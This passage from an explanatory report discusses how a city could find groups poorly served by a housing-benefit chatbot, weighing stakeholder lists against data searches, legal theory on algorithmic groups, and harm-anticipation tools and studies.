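The main objection to lists is that people write down the groups they already know about. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) quotes Metcalf and colleagues, who argue that "what is uncovered is a function of what is asked", and that this depends on who is asking. An official who has never helped a parent with a claim may not think to list people who do.

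Supporters of lists can reply that a good form prompts people to think more widely. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams filled in one of three existing assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot that was either general-purpose or interviewed job candidates. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine harms. But the systems were hypothetical, so nobody could check whether the teams had identified the people the chatbots would fail.

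Combinations of traits are also difficult to cover. Russo Botero and Scott's definition of affected groups lists 15 traits and circumstances, which make 105 pairs and 455 sets of three. A city cannot test them all, but it doesn't have to, because people who know the subject can suggest which ones matter. Johnson and colleagues recall that Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that face-recognition systems from leading companies were significantly less accurate for women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen to test that combination, and their result changed how developers assembled image collections.

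Uses also change after release. Residents might start asking the housing chatbot to write appeals against refusals, which would bring in people the official had not considered and the trial had not included. The city can update its list, but somebody has to notice the change first. A search of the trial conversations would be just as out of date, but software can repeat a search every month more easily than officials can repeat a consultation.

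### What a search offers and what it needs

The main advantage of a search is that it can find a problem without anyone suspecting it first, as it did with the city's scanned letters. It can also show that a familiar category is the wrong one. An official who heard that migrants were having trouble might pay for translations, which would not fix a garbled date.

However, a search can find only failures that are already in the data, and the city would need a list to decide whom else to recruit for the trial.

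A search also needs a way to score the answers. Suppose the judge, like the chatbot, missed the word "father" and treated the question as being about the woman herself. It would mark the answer correct, and the search would not find the slice about relatives. Caseworkers could grade a sample, which would catch this mistake if the sample included enough of these conversations. But they might still mark the chatbot's answer to the woman leaving her partner as correct if she hadn't explained her situation.

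Somebody then has to describe the slice that the search returns. One official might describe the scanned-letter slice as "long messages", another as "people in debt" and a third as "migrants". Participants in Johnson and colleagues' study often disagreed in this way. They knew about machine learning rather than the task. That hardly matters for photographs of broccoli, but it could matter a great deal for benefit claims, where a caseworker would be more likely than a machine learning specialist to recognise a garbled payment date.

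Several participants wanted to see more images to check their descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also look for examples that contradict the description. An official who believes the chatbot fails on long messages should therefore see long messages that it handled well.

### Groups that match no protected category

Equality law does not list people who paste scanned letters or people with irregular incomes. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) examines the legal position of "algorithmic groups", which AI systems create or use when making decisions about people. Some are easy to understand, such as dog owners, video gamers and single parents. Others are based on signals that mean nothing to a person, such as mouse movements or individual pixels.

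In Europe and North America, anti-discrimination law protects such a group only if somebody can link it to a protected one, which Wachter thinks is rarely possible. In the invented trial, migrants wrote a third of the conversations with scanned letters but only a fifth of all conversations. A lawyer might use this to argue that the failure disadvantages particular ethnic groups, but that case would be harder to make for the people who wrote the other two-thirds.

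Wachter considers whether the law could protect algorithmic groups in their own right. She finds that the law tends to protect traits that people cannot change or did not choose, that are irrelevant to the decision, that people have been oppressed for, or that form part of a shared social identity. Algorithmic groups usually meet few of these criteria. A lender that rejects dog owners is not necessarily treating them as inferior, either. The law also often compares a group with one that is treated better, and it is unclear which group that would be for people with a certain pattern of mouse movements.

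Wachter nevertheless argues that these groups deserve protection, because someone who cannot get a loan, a home or an education loses the same opportunities whatever the reason. People can plan around a clear criterion, as when a student works for the grades a university requires, but not around one that is hidden, vague, constantly changing or meaningless in ordinary life. For the person affected, such a criterion works like a trait they cannot change, which Wachter calls artificial immutability.

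Wachter attributes one set of objections, about power and scale, to the legal scholar Tal Zarsky. A single encounter with a bank may not involve a large imbalance of power, the harm may be as small as a slightly higher price, and the groups may not last long. The philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen defines group discrimination as treating people differently because they belong to different socially salient groups, roughly those that matter in many areas of life. That definition would exclude most algorithmic groups.

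Other responses are more sympathetic. Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, says that a person's choice of browser might accurately explain why a bank refused them a loan, but would not justify the refusal. His colleague Mélanie Gornet points out that a system could treat all groups equally by treating everyone badly. She concludes that the law should protect individuals as well as groups.

Wachter's theory fits the housing chatbot only in part. Her argument about hidden criteria applies only loosely, because the chatbot gives some residents worse answers but doesn't decide their claims or sort them by whether they paste scanned letters. Her argument about harm applies more directly, since a resident who misses a deadline because the chatbot misread a date loses the same rent money as one who misses it because the chatbot doesn't work with a screen reader. Zarsky's point about small harms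 is also weaker here, because losing housing benefit can mean losing a home. The city can test for these groups whether or not the law protects them, but a list limited to protected groups would leave out all three slices.

### Making a better list

Language models can suggest people whom an official might forget. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that starts from a short description of an AI system. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, lists the people the system could affect. The tool pairs each of them with each way the system might go wrong, such as a false alarm or a missed case, and writes an unfinished story for every pair. In one such story, the reader is a job applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected and who "may be harmed because...". Online workers and GPT-3 then complete the stories.

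The researchers tried this on five imaginary systems, including ones for hiring, loans and medical diagnosis, and collected 4,113 answers. They judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. Workers and GPT-3 gave different answers, so combining them added variety. In the loan example, workers produced an average of 9.0 types of harm for each kind of person affected and GPT-3 produced 10.3, but together they produced 13.7.

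Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, seven from the same large technology company. All nine saw plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One said they should have remembered the stress on content moderators but hadn't. Another thought assessors probably overlook the applicant's family and friends. For the housing chatbot, a tool like this might therefore suggest relatives, though perhaps as people who suffer when a claim fails rather than as users.

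The specialists warned that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reading through hundreds of them. Some wanted teams to use it only after thinking up harms themselves, and the researchers also recommend it mainly as a second check. They add that online workers tend to be young and white and that language models can repeat stereotypes, so both may overlook the same people. The study did not test whether any of the harms would occur. *Farsight* reports a similar benefit, finding that users anticipated significantly more harms with its suggestions than with existing resources, and that the harms were of the same quality.

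Records of past failures are another source of ideas. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that compares a new product with 2,034 past AI incidents and shows the most relevant ones. The system first compared them on eight features, such as the technology and the intended users. The researchers added 13 more, including which vulnerable groups an incident had affected, based on comments from 21 people familiar with AI who had tried the system.

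A language-model judge preferred the original system's suggestions to those of a generic alternative in 86.2% of comparisons, and the expanded system's in 91.4%. The judge's criteria also changed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. RiskLens can add new incidents every month, which partly answers the objection that lists go out of date. But it can draw only on reported incidents, and many chatbot failures are never reported.

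Members of the public can also contribute by writing stories. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, 106 people in the United States each wrote a short story about how personal chatbots might affect people or society. Kieslich and colleagues found undesirable effects on individuals in 40 of them, including frustration with customer-service chatbots, job losses and isolation. Some effects appeared only once or twice, and the researchers argue that these may matter only to particular groups. White participants mentioned undesirable effects more often than other participants did (59% against 44%), but the sample was small and the researchers call this analysis exploratory.

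Who writes the stories affects what they contain. *Anticipating Impacts* analyses 119 stories about AI and the news by residents of EU countries. Only ordinary news consumers wrote about harm to people's mental health, and only technology developers wrote about hacking. So a city that asked only its software supplier would probably get a different list of harms from one that asked its residents.

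Even a public exercise can leave out the people whom a chatbot serves worst. Of the 119 writers, 106 were white and 84 had a university degree. Both studies recruited fluent English speakers online and required at least 1,000 characters, though the European participants could write in their own language. Someone who struggles to write would find this task as hard as using the chatbot. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of such methods, notes that scenarios can also be used in group discussions, interviews and workshops, which would suit such residents better. The stories about personal chatbots covered many different uses, and only three concerned the law, so a city would learn more by asking specifically about housing benefits.

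### Adding a search result to the list

A city can use a search to find candidates for its list and test them the same way as the existing entries. For the housing chatbot, two or three people, including a caseworker, should first describe each slice independently and discuss any differences. They should then write a definition that does not depend on whether the chatbot failed, such as "the message contains text from a scanned letter", so that the new test includes good answers as well as bad ones.

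The city now has six entries, three from the official and three from the search. Before collecting data, it should decide how large a gap would count as a failure. Suppose the chatbot normally fails 5% of the time, and the city wants an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 15%. After a Bonferroni correction for six tests, the city needs about 77 new conversations for each entry. It can invite 77 residents to each bring a scanned letter instead of waiting for such letters to turn up in a random sample.

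The chatbot might fail 19 of the 77 people with letters, or 25%. That is below the trial's 35%, as often happens when a search has picked out the worst slices, but still far above 5%. The city can keep the entry, fix the problem and repeat the test with other residents.

Perhaps the chatbot fails only 5 of the 77 people with irregular incomes, or 6%. There were too many original failures to be a coincidence, so the description may be wrong. A caseworker rereading the trial conversations might notice that most of the failures involved people who had typed out several weeks' pay, while the new volunteers had given a monthly average. "People who report their pay week by week" would then be a new entry and need its own test on new conversations.

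The list can improve the search in return. Eight deaf residents were too few for the clustering software. If the city invites 200 because "disabled people" is on its list, a search of their conversations might show that the chatbot serves most of them well but fails those who ask how to book an interpreter.
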